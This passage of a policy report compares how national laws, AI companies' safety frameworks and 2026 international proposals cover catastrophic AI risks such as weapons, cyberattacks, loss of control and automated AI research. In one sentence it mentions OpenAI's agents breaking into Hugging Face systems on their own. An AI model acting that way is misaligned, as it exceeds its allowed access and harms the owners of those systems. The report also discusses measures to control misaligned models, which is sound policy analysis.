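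| Open-weight release | Binding, as a source of other risks | Guided, in a draft | Absent as a listed risk | Guided | Named, in research | Absent from guidance for companies | Absent, apart from a general duty | Absent | Missing entry; entry without duty; scope gap for people who modify models |
| Cross-border AI emergency | Binding, for reports to the AI Office | Absent | Binding, for reports to the state (New York from January 2027) | Guided | Absent | Guided, for incident reporting | Binding, for reports to the ministry | Guided, for sharing information | Missing entry; entry without duty; scope gap where duties stop at the border |

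## Does a gap in the lists mean a gap in protection, and would a shared list help?

Causing a harm can be illegal even if no AI risk list includes it. For weapons and cyberattacks, older laws apply to the human attacker early enough to help prevent harm, but for loss of control and automated AI research, they do very little until the harm has happened. Companies' safety frameworks fill part of this gap, but companies can rewrite them. A shared international list could make tests and incident reports comparable, though the versions available in 2026 mostly repeat risks that governments already cover.

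### Which risks older laws reach

Governments don't need an AI law to prosecute someone who builds a biological weapon. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every country to ban private groups from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and police can act before the weapon is finished.

Weapons crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which the company behind the attacker's AI model may lack. For example, the hypothetical laboratory that trained a DNA model on dangerous viruses would probably commit no weapons offence by putting it online in the hope of curing diseases.

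Computer-crime laws have the same limit, since they mostly punish people who intentionally get into a system without permission. If an agent breaks in on its own, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, there may be no person who intended it.

Export control can stop a developer before release, as the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026 with two Anthropic models. But it only restricts who receives a technology, so it would not slow automated AI research that a developer does in its own country. US rules also generally exempt material that anyone can freely obtain, so they are poorly suited to open-weight models.

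Liability law gives every developer a reason to be careful. Under EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can sue its maker without proving negligence. The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent for catastrophes. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is only $50 million.

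| Risk | Main general law | Does it apply before harm occurs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Weapons crimes; export control | Yes, against the person making the weapon; sometimes against the developer |
| Cyberattacks | Computer crime | From the first break-in, if a person intended it |
| Large-scale manipulation | Fraud and election law | Rarely |
| Loss of control and self-replication | Liability | Only as a deterrent |
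| Automated AI research | None specific to it | No |
| Failures among many agents | Competition law; banking supervision | In banking, because supervisors can demand tests |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | Treason and constitutional law | Yes, while courts and police remain independent |

Omitting loss of control or automated research from a list is therefore more serious than omitting weapons, at least for weapons risks that involve a human criminal.

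### Catch-all clauses and unknown risks

A broad clause can cover a risk that nobody thought to list. South Korea's general safety duty works this way, and so does the open search for risks in the EU's Code of Practice. This is an advantage over a closed list because legislators can't predict every hazard, but it depends on companies looking for risks that aren't listed.

AI companies' published frameworks show little sign that the companies look for new kinds of risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management. No company scored above 10% on looking for new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, suggest that adversarial testing might reveal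 some, and Nvidia mentions testing for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 describes a process for finding them.

At least six of these companies have signed the Code's safety chapter, which commits them to such a search. They may carry it out in documents that only the AI Office sees, and the study predates the Office's enforcement powers. Even so, a regulator would struggle to fine a company for overlooking a risk that no official text mentions. A catch-all clause works better alongside a list, because the list sets a minimum and the clause stops companies from treating it as complete.

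### What company frameworks add

METR's December 2025 comparison shows which threats each of the 12 frameworks covers. The figures below give the number of frameworks that cover each threat, alongside the number of jurisdictions graded "guided" or "binding" in the earlier sections.

| Risk | Company frameworks (of 12) | Jurisdictions (of 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons, alone or with other CBRN weapons | 11 | 7 |
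| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 | 7 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 | 7 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 2 | 6 |
| Self-replication | 1 | 3 |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 0 | 0 |

The counts depend on how finely a company divides its categories. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with tracking autonomous replication too, within a wider group of autonomy risks. Meta has since added loss of control to its framework.

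Companies do the most to fill the gap on automated AI research, and they are also the first to see such research. OpenAI's threshold for it is an improvement as large as a new generation of models, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. No government has anything as precise. Companies cover manipulation less than governments do.

Most companies don't explain why they exclude a risk, but OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including one. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of human influence would probably fail these criteria because nobody knows how to measure it. Cohere rejects self-replication, along with radiological and nuclear risks, because it considers the research on them immature, which is a reason to be unsure about these risks but a weak reason to stop watching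 for them.

A company can also change a voluntary threshold when it becomes inconvenient. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. The company then released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests, and a month later it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues also criticise clauses that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has already released something equally dangerous. If every company has such a clause, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

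The companies also define severe harm differently. xAI defines it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, while OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people could therefore meet xAI's definition but not OpenAI's. Under California's law it would count for either company, if it met the law's other conditions.

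California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and commitments worded this way are hard to break.

The frameworks are weakest on loss of control. The median score for measures to keep a misaligned model from causing harm was 6%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30%. Most companies described research they hoped to do, so a government that left this risk to company frameworks would be relying on plans that mostly do not exist yet.

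These scores are limited because they measure companies' written policies, not their conduct, against a standard that nuclear operators took decades to reach. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and Anthropic replaced its top-scoring policy in February 2026. But scores on unknown risks are so uniformly close to zero that one company's revision would not change the overall result much.

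### Does the strictest law protect everyone?

A company that sells one model worldwide may find it cheapest to follow the strictest law everywhere. Duties that apply to the model itself, such as testing for weapons risks and securing the weights to satisfy the EU, then benefit users in Tokyo and Singapore too. Other rules have only local effect. For example, the developer reports incidents to the EU's AI Office, not to the Japanese government, and the Commission can withdraw a model only from the EU market.

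Some developers are outside this effect. According to Stelling and colleagues, six companies, including Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax, had promised a safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit but not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. The AI Act would still apply to any of these companies that offered a powerful enough model in the EU, but it is harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there. The strictest laws also mostly don't cover small biology laboratories or models that are never released outside the company.

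Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report from a think tank in Mumbai, proposes that countries which import AI use their buying power to set conditions for any system their banks, hospitals or ministries adopt, wherever its developer is based. These conditions could apply to both Chinese and American companies. They would not stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model, because that does not involve procurement.

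### What the 2026 proposals contain

*The Essential Convergence* has the most detailed plan for a shared list. Its Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks would cover four risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), it has five parts:

- an accord on unacceptable uses
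- a protocol with common standards for managing frontier risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
- an insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety standards before covering a developer
- a "two-key" rule, under which the most dangerous scientific models need both the developer's and an independent body's approval before release

The accord would be narrower than the list of four, ruling out only AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI capable of irreversible loss of control. An article that GCSP republished adds a compute threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It claims that China's TC260 has a tier near that threshold, but TC260's grading scheme does not use training compute, so there is less agreement to build on than the article suggests.

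The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has government backing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names cyber and CBRN misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control. It also covers some subjects that most national lists cover poorly. In it, developers promise a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, and acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

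The declaration sets no thresholds or deadlines. Its signatories commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but leave open whether they need a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, so their number depends on the date. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries, and the Dutch page lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

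Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that his worries included AI-driven falsehoods and AI in nuclear command, which he called "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). National AI rules mostly leave out the nuclear risk. Guterres proposed common baselines for frontier systems without saying what they should be.

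American and Chinese statements are less specific. In May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In a UN speech in September, President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). These positions are compatible if Washington wants a bilateral deal on one danger but no international regulator. President Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. His statements concern a different danger and, like the American ones, give no threshold.

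| Proposal | Risks it names | Thresholds | Backing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Compact, July 2026 | Cyber; biological and chemical; manipulation; loss of control | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | A think tank and several humanitarian and security organisations |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyber; CBRN; autonomy; misalignment and loss of control | None | Nine countries by the Dutch count; not the United States or China |
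| Guterres's appeal, November 2026 | Military AI, nuclear command and falsehoods, in a related speech | None | The Secretary-General |
| US statements, May and September 2026 | Misuse by terrorists and rogue actors | None | The US administration |
| Chinese statements, July and September 2026 | Loss of control | None | President Xi |

### What a shared list would improve

Test results are hard to compare without common definitions. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's chatbots as the baseline could test an equally helpful model and report almost no effect. A shared list entry that fixed the baseline would make the two results comparable. The Paris signatories have agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, but this helps little if they measure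 different things.

Incident reports have the same problem. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, a signatory of the EU Code may have to report it within five days, while California's law does not require a report. At a Security Council meeting in September, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and classifying incidents. Shared standards would also help companies, which could write one report instead of several.

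The benefit of common thresholds is more doubtful. Setting every threshold at 10^26 FLOP would make things simpler for developers, but the EU would no longer presume systemic risk for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, including the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

### Where a shared list could go wrong

A list set by a treaty that takes years to negotiate may be hard to change. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well under the Compact's threshold. Supporters of the Compact want regular reviews for this reason.

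The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how lists can fall out of date and how a treaty can guard against that. Its members first added chemicals to its control lists in 2019, 22 years after it took effect and a year after an attack in England with an unlisted nerve agent. But the attack still clearly violated the convention, which also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. An AI agreement could likewise combine a general duty with a list in an annex, which a technical body could revise without reopening the whole treaty. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a framework with annexes that governments can negotiate.

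Negotiators may also settle on the weakest wording that everyone can accept. According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed at Seoul in 2024 that the next summit would define risk thresholds. The declaration from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained none, and ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain refused to sign it partly because it lacked "practical clarity". A weak shared list does least damage if it is a minimum that countries may exceed, and more if companies can use it to argue that stricter national laws are unnecessary.

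Shared wording can also hide political disagreement. The EU and China could both accept the Compact's entry on manipulation, the EU to protect voters from deception and China to limit what people can say about the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such agreements avoid the problem by leaving out disputed subjects. Experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) doubted that any single process could produce scientific agreement on AI's risks, because it would have to meet too many conflicting requirements. But a shared list needs less agreement than that, since governments can adopt the same definition of a serious incident while disagreeing about how likely one is.

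A shared list limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control looks achievable, since both the Compact and the Paris Call already include all three. It would make existing rules easier to compare and enforce, but would fill few of the gaps. Neither document includes concentration of power, which Bengio named as one of three major threats when he addressed the Security Council. Any agreement on that risk would need the consent of the governments it is meant to restrain.
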